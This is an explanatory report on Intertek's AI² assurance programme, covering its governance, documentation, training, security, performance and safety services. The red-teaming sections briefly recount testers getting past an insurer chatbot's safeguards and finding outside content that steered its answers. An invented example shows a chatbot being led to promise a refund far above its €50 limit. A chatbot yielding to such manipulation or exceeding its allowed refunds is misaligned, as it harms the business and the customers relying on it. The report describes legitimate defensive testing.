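# Intertek AI²: the structure and services of Intertek's AI assurance programme

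## What Intertek launched and how it fits the company's business

Intertek AI² is a set of services that Intertek, a testing and certification company based in London, sells to organisations that build or use artificial intelligence. The services include advice on AI governance, help with technical documentation, security testing and performance testing. Intertek launched the programme on 24 June 2025 and calls it the world's first independent end-to-end AI assurance programme. Assurance here means gathering and assessing evidence about a product, system or organisation so that other people have good grounds to trust it. Nearly everything public about AI² comes from Intertek, mostly as marketing or investor material, so its descriptions of the services are not proof of their results.

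### A testing company and its four kinds of service

Intertek traces its business back more than 130 years. According to a timeline carried by Euronext, Charterhouse Development Capital, a private equity firm, bought Inchcape Testing Services in 1996 and renamed it Intertek Testing Services. The company joined the London Stock Exchange in 2002 and the FTSE 100, the index of the exchange's largest companies, in 2009. Intertek's *Annual Report & Accounts 2025* lists revenue of £3,431.6m for the year, 45,425 employees, and more than 1,000 laboratories and offices in over 100 countries.

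Clients pay Intertek to check things such as toys, fuel cargoes, food factories and solar panels. The company divides this work into assurance, testing, inspection and certification, which it abbreviates to ATIC.

In testing, a laboratory engineer boils a kettle dry, measures whether current leaks into the casing, and compares the readings with the limits in a safety standard. In inspection, an inspector opens cartons at the factory or the port and checks that the kettles about to ship match the sample that passed. In certification, a certification body weighs the evidence against the standard and formally decides whether to issue a certificate. Assurance, as Intertek uses the word within ATIC, covers the company that makes the kettle. An auditor asks how the firm chooses its supplier of heating elements, who approves a change of plastic, and what staff do when a customer reports a burn.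 These questions matter because even if a kettle passes every test, a switch to a cheaper part can later lead to a recall.

Testing is still the core of the business. It brought in 45% of group revenue in 2025, against 24% for inspection, 22% for assurance and 9% for certification.

Intertek sells all four services together under the name Total Quality Assurance (TQA). It defines TQA as going beyond the industry's traditional trio of testing, inspection and certification, and says it made the switch about a decade ago. Intertek reasons that risk enters a client's business at every step, from research and raw materials through component suppliers, manufacturing and transport to the shop, so checks should cover the whole chain. For data centres, for example, it offers services at each stage from choosing the site to decommissioning the building. Selling the services together can also bring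 in more business, because a client who came for a laboratory test may also buy an audit. Intertek lists "ATIC-selling initiatives" among its defences against losing market share.

AI² applies this model to AI systems instead of data centres. Lacroix writes in the *Chief Executive Officer's letter*, part of the same annual report, that the programme covers the whole AI life cycle, from the first idea through deployment and beyond. Intertek proposes to manage AI in much the same way as other sources of risk in a client's operations, such as unreliable suppliers and faulty components.

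Intertek's century of product testing applies only partly to AI. A kettle sold to a customer is, within tolerances, the same as the one tested in the laboratory, but an AI system can behave differently once its users, its inputs or the model underneath it change. A test passed in March may be a poor guide to how the same product behaves in September. That is a decent argument for covering the life cycle, but it also makes Intertek's experience with kettles weaker evidence of competence in AI than the company's publicity implies.

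The word "assurance" also has a broader meaning in the phrase "AI assurance programme", where it covers everything, including testing and certification, than in ATIC, where it names one of four services. The British government uses the broader sense. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems, with techniques that range from risk assessment to formal mathematical proof. But the department adds that assurance providers need agreed technical standards to work against, and that "without standards we have advice, not assurance." This condition is relevant to each AI² service because the programme includes a good deal of advice.

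### From an audit service to a programme

On 24 April 2024, fourteen months before AI² launched, Intertek (2024) announced that its Business Assurance arm would offer auditing and certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles, processes and records through which an organisation governs how it develops or uses AI. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC had published the standard in December 2023.

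This service was a forerunner of AI². In the 2024 announcement, Intertek did not use the name AI², describe the four-part structure or offer to test AI systems. An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 examines how an organisation runs its AI work but does not test the AI systems themselves.

Intertek also pitched the two offers differently. In 2024 it presented the new audits as building on Total Sustainability Assurance, its programme for checking companies' environmental and social performance, and told clients that the audits would help them meet their corporate social responsibilities. The June 2025 launch text for AI² mentions sustainability only as one item in a list. It emphasises the company's TQA expertise and laboratories, and focuses on quality, safety and compliance risks.

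The change was probably partly practical. A sustainability programme suits an audit of policies and conduct, but red teaming and performance testing need engineers, and Intertek already sells engineering under the TQA label. The sustainability framing has since faded from the audits as well. The description of the ISO/IEC 42001 service in Intertek's 2025 annual report covers risk, governance, ethics and security but omits sustainability. The report also dates the addition of the service to 2025, although Intertek announced it in April 2024. The earlier date is more reliable because the announcement was written at the time.

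### What the launch announcement contains

Intertek's own material gives two dates for the launch. The copy on the company's website is dated 23 June 2025, while the notice to the London Stock Exchange (Intertek, 2025) is dated 24 June. The stock-exchange date is the formal one, and press coverage appeared that morning.

Intertek (2025) opens the website version by arguing that companies are investing heavily in AI to improve customer service and productivity, and that they face "significant ethical, compliance, and quality risks" from a technology it calls new and unproven. Both versions add that the spread of AI creates risks for governments, companies, consumers and employees. Intertek doesn't cite any incidents, failure rates or estimates of what a badly governed system costs its owner in either version, so readers learn which types of risk the programme addresses but not how large they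 are.

The programme has four modules:

- **Governed AI** helps a client set up risk and quality management, oversight and a plan for complying with rules such as the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, and with ISO/IEC 42001.
- **Transparent AI** produces technical documentation and ways of explaining an AI system's behaviour to the different people who deal with it.
- **Secure AI** covers cybersecurity for AI systems, including red teaming, which is authorised adversarial testing that looks for ways to make a system fail or cause harm.
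- **Safe AI** tests and validates the system itself, checks the quality of its data, and looks for bias across different populations and uses.

In some of the modules' work, Intertek helps to build something, such as a governance structure or a set of documents. In the rest, it checks something that already exists, as in the "independent performance verification" promised under Safe AI.

André Lacroix, Intertek's chief executive, argued that organisations are racing to put AI into their systems and products, and that AI² will let them "power ahead" with AI that is smarter, safer and trusted. He presents assurance as a way to adopt AI faster and does not raise the possibility that a check might end with advice to stop. This argument is reasonable for a customer whose lawyers or insurers are holding up a project. It is less reassuring to members of the public affected by the system, who benefit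 from a check only if a product can fail it.

### How far the word "first" holds

Intertek describes AI² as the world's first *independent* end-to-end AI assurance programme in the body of its stock-exchange notice, but the notice's headline and the chair's letter in Intertek's *Directors' report* for 2025 omit the word "independent". Omitting it makes the claim stronger, because being first then also requires that no AI developer or software vendor had already run such a programme for its own customers. Hennessey (2025), in *Intertek launches "world's first" end-to-end AI assurance programme*, a report for the news agency Alliance News, kept "world's first" in quotation marks and attributed the phrase to the company.

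Independent checks of AI existed before AI², so "first" would be false if it meant the first such checks. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers to have an independent bias audit for certain automated hiring tools, and outside auditors were selling these audits two years before AI² appeared. In January 2025, the AI developer Anthropic announced that Schellman, an American certification body, had certified Anthropic's AI management system to ISO/IEC 42001. Intertek's own audit service dates from 2024.

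Combining such checks was not new either. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in February 2024 that the government had been encouraging an AI assurance "ecosystem" since 2021. Its guide lists risk assessments, impact assessments, bias audits, compliance audits, conformity assessments (checks that a product meets the relevant requirements before it goes on sale) and formal verification, and recommends that organisations combine them across the AI life cycle. This closely resembles AI², which launched sixteen months later, although the guide is meant for a whole market rather than describing one firm's services.

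Intertek's claim to be first could well be true in a narrower sense. It may have been the first company without a stake in the AI product to combine governance, documentation, security and performance testing under one brand and offer them for every stage of a system's life. Checking this would require a comparison with what the other large testing and audit firms sold in June 2025, and a definition of "end-to-end" strict enough to exclude some of them. Intertek's announcement included neither. Even if Intertek was first, that has no bearing on how good the tests are.

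### AI² in the 2025 annual report

Intertek covers AI² in three places in the Strategic Report, the first volume of its annual report: a page on innovation, Lacroix's letter, and a short item in the review of the Consumer Products division. It repeats its claim to be first in all three. On the innovation page, it also writes that new services, including AI², are "already helping our clients", but it names no client.

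Intertek does not give revenue, client or staff numbers for AI² in its Strategic Report. Large companies seldom report separately on a service that is six months old, so the omission does not show that the programme is failing. But Intertek does report some small figures. In the same volume, it attributes £35.5m of 2025 revenue, about 1% of the group total, to recent acquisitions and states their profit margin. AI² was most likely too small in its first half-year to report separately, but an outsider cannot tell whether it had a handful of contracts or several dozen.

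AI²'s place in the organisation is also unclear. Intertek lists it under Consumer Products, the division for toys, textiles and electrical goods, which had revenue of £983.4m. The ISO/IEC 42001 service appears under Corporate Assurance, which had revenue of £514.0m. The executive Intertek quotes praising AI² on the innovation page, Ali Knapp, runs People Assurance, a training business that the report covers under Corporate Assurance. Much of her statement concerns Intertek's own use of AI-generated video to train clients' staff, rather than checking other organisations' AI.

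The one sign of investment beyond the brand is an AI laboratory that Intertek established in London during 2025. According to the chair's letter, Intertek did so "recognising the transformative opportunities AI presents for our industry". The letter does not connect the laboratory to AI², and its wording would fit a laboratory that develops AI tools for Intertek's own inspectors just as well as one that tests clients' systems.

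### A change of owner

Intertek, which runs AI², will soon have a new owner. EQT, a Swedish private equity group, offered £51.50 a share for Intertek on 10 April 2026, and Intertek rejected the offer three days later. It then announced a plan to separate its energy and infrastructure work from its testing and assurance work. Several shareholders pressed the board to talk to EQT instead, as Euronext reported.

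The two sides reached agreement on 18 June 2026. Investegate's *Recommended Final Cash Offer* sets the price at £60.00 a share in cash, and shareholders also keep a dividend of 107.7 pence. The cash price values Intertek's shares at about £9.3 billion and is 59% above their £37.70 close on the day before EQT's first approach. The shares had traded at £47.86 on the morning of the AI² launch. Two Abu Dhabi state investors, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and Mubadala, will hold minority stakes.

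Shareholders approved the deal on 6 August 2026. Completion had been due in the last quarter of 2026 or the first quarter of 2027. The parties now expect it in the first quarter of 2027 and have received most of the competition and foreign-investment approvals, according to the summary in Investegate's *Interim Update on Conditions and Scheme Timetable*.

EQT's published reasons for buying Intertek mention AI but leave the future of AI² open. According to RTTNews' *Intertek Group agrees to be acquired by EQT*, EQT expects innovation at Intertek to depend on "greater AI adoption", which again concerns the company's own use of the technology. A private owner could put more money into the programme or fold it into another service. Either way, outsiders may find it harder to follow, because a company that leaves the stock exchange no longer has to publish the annual report and market notices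 required of a listed company.

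## Governance reviews, documentation and training

The fullest public guide to what AI² contains is a table on the programme's web page, which sets four stages of work against four legal or technical frameworks and five industries. In Discover and Plan, Intertek works out which rules apply and what the client lacks. In Strengthen and Assure, it provides training and helps with documents. In Test and Assess, it checks the result. The last stage is Certify and Lead. Intertek added the table later. In an earlier version of the page, it described AI² simply as a portfolio of "Consulting, Training, and Assurance".

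Some terms in the table come from EU law. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, are those on which the AI Act places its strictest requirements short of a ban. For limited-risk systems, the main requirement is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. A technical file is the set of documents a manufacturer uses to show that a product meets the law.

| | Discover and Plan | Strengthen and Assure | Test and Assess | Certify and Lead |
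|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Gap analysis | Three courses | – | Certification |
| AI Act, high risk | Gap analysis | Courses, technical file | High-risk assessment | – |
| AI Act, limited risk | Transparency gap analysis | Course, technical file | Transparency assessment | – |
| Generative AI | Regulatory screening, gap analysis against the EU code | Course, technical file | Assessment against the code, red teaming | – |
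| Industrial | Regulatory screening, gap analysis | Course, technical file | High-risk assessment | – |
| Medical | Regulatory screening, gap analysis | Courses, technical file | High-risk assessment | – |
| Retail | Regulatory screening, gap analysis | Courses, technical file | Transparency assessment, red teaming | – |
| Consumer electronics | Regulatory screening, gap analysis | Courses, technical file | Transparency assessment | Performance validation |
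| Information technology | Regulatory screening, gap analysis | Courses, technical file | Transparency assessment | Performance validation |

### How far "end-to-end" holds

Only the ISO/IEC 42001 row of the table ends in certification, and it has nothing under Test and Assess, as one would expect of a management-system audit. The table therefore lists no service in which Intertek tests a client's AI system and then certifies it. Every other row includes an assessment. For consumer electronics and information technology, Intertek also offers an "Independent Performance Validation" that seems to belong to the last stage, but a validation is evidence of how a product performs, not a certificate.

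The law explains part of this. The AI Act provides no certificate for limited-risk systems, and it lets the providers of many high-risk systems carry out the final conformity assessment themselves. Other high-risk systems need a notified body, an organisation designated by an EU member state to assess products. Intertek has little scope to sell a certificate where the law does not provide for one. Still, six of the nine rows have no entry under Certify and Lead.

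Intertek promises to cover a product's whole life cycle, but the stages in the table follow the order in which a client buys services. No cell covers retraining, retirement or monitoring after release. Elsewhere on the page, Intertek does list threat monitoring under Secure AI and, under Safe AI, checks for drift, the loss of accuracy as real conditions move away from the training data.

"End-to-end" is therefore a fair description of the AI² catalogue, but clients can buy the modules one at a time. A company that mentions AI² in its publicity may have gone through every stage or bought only a single gap analysis.

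### The Governed AI reviews

Besides ISO/IEC 42001 training and certification, Intertek lists three services under Governed AI: risk management, quality management and governance.

Intertek applies two guides to risk management. ISO/IEC 23894, a 2023 international standard, adapts general risk management guidance to AI. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the same year, divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing. A reviewer who follows them looks for a list of the client's AI systems and a record of what could go wrong with each, whom it could hurt, and how likely and serious the harm is. The reviewer then checks how the client has decided to treat each risk. For example, a bank whose model may misjudge self-employed applicants could retrain the model, send those cases to a person, or accept the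 risk and record who accepted it.

Intertek says its approach "embeds risk thinking" into decisions, but it does not specify what the client receives at the end. Such work usually produces a risk register with a treatment plan. Neither guide sets a pass mark, so the service is closer to advice than to assurance as the British government defines it.

The quality management review has a firmer basis in EN 18286, a European standard for organisations that provide AI systems. The standard covers their quality management system, which is the set of procedures by which they design, check, release and correct their AI systems. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, wrote it for use in any sector, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first published standard in support of the AI Act. BSI, the British standards body, says in *EN 18286 provides a framework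 for AI quality management* (2026) that the standard corresponds to Article 17 of the Act and matters most to providers of high-risk systems. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Providers that follow it are therefore legally presumed to meet the parts of the Act that it covers.

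Intertek assesses a client's controls against EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 together, and mentions quality objectives, life-cycle documentation and "improvement loops". A reviewer might pick one faulty model update and ask who approved its release, which tests it had passed, how the client learned of the fault and what it changed afterwards. The client would presumably get a list of missing or weak procedures, although Intertek doesn't say so. Intertek was probably advertising this review by late May 2026, judging by the newest blog post on one copy of the page. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the approval of EN 18286 to June, so any review before then must have used a draft.

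Intertek's governance review covers roles, responsibilities, documentation and audits. A sensible reviewer would begin with the client's legal role, because the AI Act places more duties on a provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, than on a deployer, which uses it. The reviewer would then ask who can approve a new use of AI, who can stop one, and whether that person hears about problems in time. Intertek says the review helps organisations "operationalize control" over their AI systems. A client could reasonably expect a chart of responsibilities with the gaps marked.

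### Gap analyses and technical files

A gap analysis compares what an organisation does now with what a standard or law requires. Intertek lists it under Transparent AI as a "pre-assessment" and, unusually, specifies the output, "a clear action plan". It is meant to spare the client expensive surprises in a later formal evaluation. A manufacturer might learn, for example, that it has good test results but no record of where its training data came from.

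Clients can do some of this work themselves. Intertek Inform, which sells standards for the group, describes the gap analysis for ISO/IEC 42001 as a step in which the organisation evaluates its own processes. A client that pays Intertek to do it is mostly buying experience of how assessors interpret the requirements. Six rows of the table also include a "Global Regulatory Screening", which presumably identifies the rules in each country where the client sells, but Intertek does not list the countries.

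Intertek offers help with the technical file in every row except ISO/IEC 42001. For a high-risk system, the AI Act requires the file to cover areas including the system's purpose, design, data, testing, risk management and human oversight. The Act does not require this file for a limited-risk system, so Intertek's help there must be either voluntary good practice or work towards another law, such as the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected products. Intertek may also help to write a file at one stage and assess it at the next. This would create a conflict between its roles as adviser and assessor, which matters most when the assessment leads to a certificate.

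### Human oversight and explainability

For high-risk systems, Intertek reviews intervention points, escalation paths and accountability for decisions. In a hospital that uses software to rank emergency patients, for example, an intervention point is the moment when a nurse can overrule a low ranking. The escalation path takes a doubtful case to a senior doctor. Accountability means the hospital's records show who made the final decision.

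The explainability review covers how a client explains its model's behaviour. The benchmarks Intertek names are ISO/IEC TS 6254, which covers the aims and methods of explaining machine-learning models, and ISO/IEC 12792, which sets out a common scheme for the information an organisation can disclose about an AI system. Different readers need different explanations. A rejected loan applicant wants the reasons for the decision, an engineer wants to know which inputs changed the score, and a regulator may ask how the bank knows the stated reasons are the real ones. The regulator's question is the hardest to answer because explanation software can produce a plausible account that does not match how the model reached its output.

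Intertek lists a very similar explainability check under Safe AI, but that one covers the model's outputs as well as its documentation. Because the modules overlap, a client buying both should ask whether it is paying for the same review twice.

### The EU code for general-purpose AI

For generative AI, Intertek offers a gap analysis and an assessment against the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. General-purpose models can perform many tasks, and other companies build products on them. According to ICAEW's *European Commission unveils AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, after a year of drafting in which 13 independent experts took input from more than 1,400 stakeholders.

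The code has three chapters. Under the transparency chapter, developers document their models. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the copyright chapter commits them to respect notices that reserve rights against web crawlers, use technical safeguards against infringing outputs, and give copyright holders a contact and a way to complain. Under the safety and security chapter, which is the longest, developers adopt a written framework for assessing and reducing systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin note in *GPAI Code of Practice* that this chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, while the other two apply to every provider.

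Signing the code is voluntary, but Muller and Teilhard De Chardin expect that signatories may face fewer audits and easier information requests. The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard such as EN 18286. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) that following the code gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, describe the code as a way to help companies comply while other bodies write the technical standards.

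Intertek does not describe its method for either service. The gap analysis would presumably compare a developer's model documentation, copyright policy and, where relevant, safety framework with each commitment in the code, and the assessment would then check whether the developer had closed the gaps. Intertek's verdict would not bind the Commission, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The market is narrow because the code is for companies that develop models, and most businesses that use generative AI buy the model from someone else.

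### Training

Training is the best-documented part of AI². SAI Global's *Your Learning Journey*, a catalogue from Intertek's Australian assurance business, lists five courses related to ISO/IEC 42001, and Intertek's Swedish site offers half-day courses on EU law.

| Course | Length | Audience | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 foundation | 1 day | Business leaders and professionals who want an overview | SAI Global |
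| ISO/IEC 42001 lead implementer | 3 days | Professionals who will set up an AI management system | SAI Global |
| Auditing ISO/IEC 42001 | 2 days | People who audit their organisation's AI management system | SAI Global |
| ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor | 5 days | Future lead auditors, including external ones | SAI Global |
| AI risk and impact assessment | 5 hours, online | People who build AI, oversee governance or handle compliance | SAI Global |
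| EU AI Act | Half a day | Development and compliance staff for connected products with AI | Intertek |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Half a day | Development and compliance staff for connected products | Intertek |

The two-day auditing course is part of the five-day one. In Britain, the foundation course costs £495 plus VAT, according to Intertek's *ISO 42001 AI Foundation*. Intertek's *Information Security Artificial Intelligence* listed the three-day implementer classes of 2026 at £1,295 plus VAT. The AI Act course costs €560, and Intertek's *Requirements under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* gives 11 May 2027 as the next date. Participants learn how the Act sorts products by risk, when a manufacturer needs a notified body, and what documents and monitoring the Act requires. Nico Schmidt, Intertek's chief AI architect, is one of the teachers. He has designed and assessed machine-learning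 systems for robotics and autonomous driving.

People who complete the foundation course receive a certificate from Intertek SAI Global. The certificate is evidence of what the holder has studied, but it does not show whether the holder's employer manages AI well.

### An invented example: a retailer's chatbot

The company and findings in this example are invented, but the stages follow the retail row of Intertek's table. A clothing retailer in Ireland runs a customer-service chatbot on a model it buys from an outside developer. The chatbot answers questions about orders and can grant refunds of up to €50.

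In Discover and Plan, the retailer gives Intertek a description of the chatbot, the supplier's contract, a list of the countries it serves and its existing policies. Intertek returns an action plan and a list of the laws that apply. It classes the chatbot as limited-risk and finds that customers are not told they are talking to an AI, that no manager is responsible for the chatbot, and that nobody records changes to its instructions.

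Strengthen and Assure starts from the action plan. The customer-service manager takes a course on the AI Act and becomes the chatbot's owner. With Intertek's help, the retailer writes a file that records the model version, the refund limit and a rule that the chatbot must hand a customer to a human after two failed answers. The retailer also adds a notice at the start of each chat.

Intertek needs the file and access to the chatbot for Test and Assess. The transparency assessment shows that the notice is missing from the mobile app. During red teaming, a tester gets the chatbot to promise a €400 refund. The retailer receives both findings in a report, fixes the faults and asks for a retest.

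The retail row has no entry under Certify and Lead. The retailer could separately seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification, which would be based on evidence of how it manages its AI. If it passed, the certificate would cover its management system, so it could not truthfully advertise the chatbot as certified.

### Why a documented control may still fail

If Intertek had only read the retailer's file, the reviewer would have found the hand-over rule, the name of the manager responsible and perhaps a flow chart. Those documents show that the control exists, but not that anyone answers on the Saturday before Christmas. To find that out, a reviewer would have to sample real chats, count how many the chatbot should have handed over and how many it did, and measure how long customers waited.

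Financial auditors make the same distinction when they test a control's design separately from its operation over time. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* likewise treats systems, data, designs, claims and organisations as separate things to assess, and distinguishes testing from activities such as inspection and certification. A good result for an organisation's procedures therefore can't replace a test of its AI system.

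Human oversight is especially easy to overrate from documents alone. A manual may let an employee overrule a system, but an employee who has only ten seconds for each case may simply agree every time. Intertek writes that it reviews how oversight is "defined and implemented", which suggests that it does more than read documents. But it does not state whether its reviewers watch people at work or sample their decisions, and a client should find this out before signing a contract.

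Reading the documents first still makes sense because it takes little effort and can expose serious faults. If the retailer's file contained no hand-over rule, the reviewer could report the gap without running any test chats.

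## Testing AI systems for security, reliability and safety

In two of the AI² modules, Secure AI and Safe AI, Intertek examines the client's AI system or its data directly.

### Security assessments and the OWASP lists

Intertek assesses security at the infrastructure, application and model layers. For a shop's chatbot, the infrastructure is the servers and cloud accounts, the application is the web page and the code that connects it to customer records, and the model writes the replies. The layers need testing together because a chatbot that refuses to discuss other people's orders offers little protection if a badly configured database lets anyone read them.

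Intertek decides what to look for using ISO/IEC 23894, the risk guide it also uses in Governed AI, and two lists from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. The first list covers risks to machine learning in general, including data poisoning (corrupting training data) and model extraction (stealing a model through its answers). The second covers large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Intertek (2025) describes it as a ranking of the most critical risks in real applications, with prompt injection (manipulating a model through the text it receives) at the top.

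OWASP has since added a list for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. Intertek's *The 2026 OWASP Top 10 for Agentic AI Applications* covers risks including excessive privileges, misused tools and badly managed memory. Intertek recommends the OWASP list but does not name it on the AI² page.

None of the lists has a pass mark. A report "mapped to" the OWASP Top 10 shows which kinds of fault the testers looked for, but even a system with serious faults in all ten categories could have such a report.

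### Red teaming and retests

Intertek's *Strengthen Trust and Security in Generative & Agentic AI* describes two kinds of red teaming. Testers check whether a language model protects sensitive information and refuses harmful requests, and whether an agent stays within its intended boundaries when it works with other systems. Intertek combines its own AI-powered tools with manual testing and gives the client a report on the weaknesses and how to fix them.

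Clients can also subscribe to "Continuous AI Assurance", in which Intertek repeats the red teaming at intervals, tracks new methods of attack, and retests faults that the client has fixed. It also offers a new assessment whenever the client changes the model, data or configuration.

The subscription helps with products that change after a test, but only if someone notices the change. A retailer that rents its model from a developer may not hear of every update, so its contracts should specify who tells Intertek. The service description gives no test frequency, price or deadline for a retest.

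### Three case studies

Intertek has published case studies of three unnamed red-teaming clients. One of them, *Safeguarding the digital customer journey in financial services*, describes a two-week black-box test of an insurer's website chatbot, in which testers had only the access of an anonymous visitor. They got past some of the chatbot's safeguards and found that unverified outside content could influence its answers. They also found faults in the web application around the model, which supports Intertek's case for testing the layers together.

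Intertek's *From risk to resilience* describes the company's work for a professional services firm with an AI legal assistant. Intertek tested the model, the web interfaces and the cloud configuration, and found high-severity weaknesses, including filters that missed some restricted content. The firm fixed the weaknesses, and Intertek retested the assistant.

For a British government department, the testers produced so many outputs that they used a language model to grade them. According to Intertek's *Securing government innovation in the age of AI*, the grading took place on isolated local equipment and followed "strict security rubrics". Using a model is a sensible way to grade so many outputs, but the model can make mistakes too. Intertek has not published the rubrics or a figure for how often the model agreed with human experts, and a reader would need both to judge the results.

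The case studies are the best public evidence that Intertek's tests can uncover real faults, but much weaker evidence of how secure the systems became. All three end with the client going ahead with confidence, but Intertek does not report how many attacks its testers tried, what share succeeded, or how that share changed after the fixes.

Intertek also uses AI in its own tools, which raises a question of quality control. In July 2026, CREST, a cybersecurity industry body, introduced an optional accreditation for firms that use AI in penetration testing, the authorised hacking of a client's systems. *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) lists the first ten firms to receive it, and Intertek is not among them. Its absence is weak evidence about its competence because the scheme is so new, but clients could ask whether it plans to apply.

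### Performance, drift and robustness

Under Safe AI, Intertek checks a client's performance claims. It also checks whether the model remains stable, handles data unlike its training data, and stays accurate over time. A tester can detect drift by repeating the original measurement on recent data with known answers. Wayne Stewart, who leads Intertek's AI assurance business, argues in Intertek's *AI Quality Assurance Isn't Optional Anymore* (2026) that a company cannot validate an AI system once and assume it stays reliable. By that reasoning, clients should repeat the performance validation that Intertek sells for consumer electronics, though Intertek does not recommend how often.

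Robustness testing covers stress, noisy data and edge cases, which are rare inputs near the limit of what a system should handle. Intertek bases this work on ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021, though it omits the "TR", which stands for technical report, from the name. The stated purpose of ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) is to provide background on existing methods.

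Those methods are of three types. A statistical test measures performance over many inputs. A formal method proves mathematically that the output stays within set limits for a defined range of inputs. An empirical test uses trials and expert judgement. Intertek does not specify which it uses. The choice matters because a proof covers every input in its range, while a statistical test covers a sample. A newer specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), gives an overview of testing AI systems, but Intertek does not list it on the AI² page.

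### Worked illustration: what "validated" can mean

In this invented example, a camera on a warehouse vehicle classifies images by whether a person is in the way. It gets 950 of 1,000 clean images right, and 880 of another 1,000 with the grainy noise of a dim aisle, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 88%.

Both scores come from samples, so the system's true accuracy on each kind of image may be somewhat higher or lower. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* images, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The table compares the margins for 1,000 images with those for 100 at the same percentages.

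| Result | Margin with 1,000 images per test | Margin with 100 images per test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, 95% | ± 1.4 points | ± 4.3 points |
| Noisy images, 88% | ± 2.0 points | ± 6.4 points |
| Fall of 7 points | ± 2.4 points | ± 7.7 points |

The fall is clearly real with 1,000 images per test, but with 100 the margin of error is larger than the fall, so the tester could not rule out chance.

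Whether the system passes also depends on the threshold and how the buyer applies it. Suppose the buyer requires 94% accuracy. The system scores 95% on clean images, with a range of 93.6% to 96.4%. It passes if only the score must reach 94%, but fails if a more cautious buyer requires the bottom of the range to reach 94%. On noisy images it fails under either rule. A manufacturer could still advertise the system as "independently validated at 95% accuracy" without mentioning its performance in dim aisles.

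*Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK* (Crick, 2026) makes the general point that users need to know a test's conditions, its uncertainty and how far the results apply in their own setting. Testing methods are still developing, and in September 2026 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, was collecting evidence on which AI testing problems its new Centre for AI Measurement should tackle first.

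### Data quality and bias

An overall score can also be high when the system works badly for one group. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 clean images show wheelchair users and the camera misses 10 of them. Its accuracy for that group is 75%, even though it still scores 95% overall. With 40 images, the margin of error on the 75% is about 13 percentage points, so the tester would need more pictures of wheelchair users to estimate the camera's accuracy for them precisely.

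Intertek reviews datasets against the ISO/IEC 5259 series, which covers qualities such as accuracy, completeness, timeliness and representativeness. For the camera, a reviewer would check whether the labels are right, whether night shifts are missing, whether the pictures predate a change of uniform, and whether they show the people who actually work there. The series includes measures of data quality and requirements for managing it, but the organisation has to choose a quality target that suits how it will use the data.

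To address bias, Intertek uses the principles in ISO/IEC TR 24027, a guide to finding and measuring it, and ISO/IEC TS 12791, which describes ways to reduce it. Neither document can determine what counts as fair in a particular case. For example, if half the applicants in one group and a quarter in another are qualified, a hiring tool that selects all the qualified applicants and no others passes a test of equal error rates but fails a test of equal selection rates. Intertek says it guides clients on corrective action when it finds disparities, but it does not publish which fairness measure it applies or how large a gap it accepts.

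### AI beside a machine's safety functions

A safety function is a part of a machine's control system that prevents injury, such as a scanner that stops a robot when someone comes too close. Intertek assesses how AI components interact with these functions. It cites IEC 61508, which covers electrical and electronic safety systems across industries, and ISO 13849, which covers the safety-related controls of machines.

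Both standards set failure-rate targets that depend on the risk. A control at performance level d, the second-highest of the five levels in ISO 13849, must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three million hours, or some 340 years, of operation without a dangerous failure. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the design and component failure data. This method does not work for a neural network, because its mistakes come from its training rather than from worn-out parts.

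ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI-controlled machine, and the use of AI to design safety functions. It suggests protections such as redundancy and supervision that keeps the AI within fixed limits. Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* explains that a technical report offers guidance instead of mandatory requirements.

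Suppose a warehouse robot uses AI to choose its route and speed, and a conventional scanner to stop it. At 2 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1.2 metres to stop, so a scanner that detects people at 1.5 metres is sufficient. If a software update then allows the AI to drive at 3 metres a second, the stopping distance rises to 2.55 metres. The scanner still works as before, but at that speed the robot can no longer stop in time. An assessor would therefore check that a separate control limits the speed, whatever the AI requests.

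Intertek's *Minimize risk and meet regulatory requirements for AI-Enabled Industrial Machinery* also covers stress tests under temperature changes, electromagnetic interference and heavy use. Intertek also helps clients validate AI in digital twins (computer simulations of physical systems), where clients can explore dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk.

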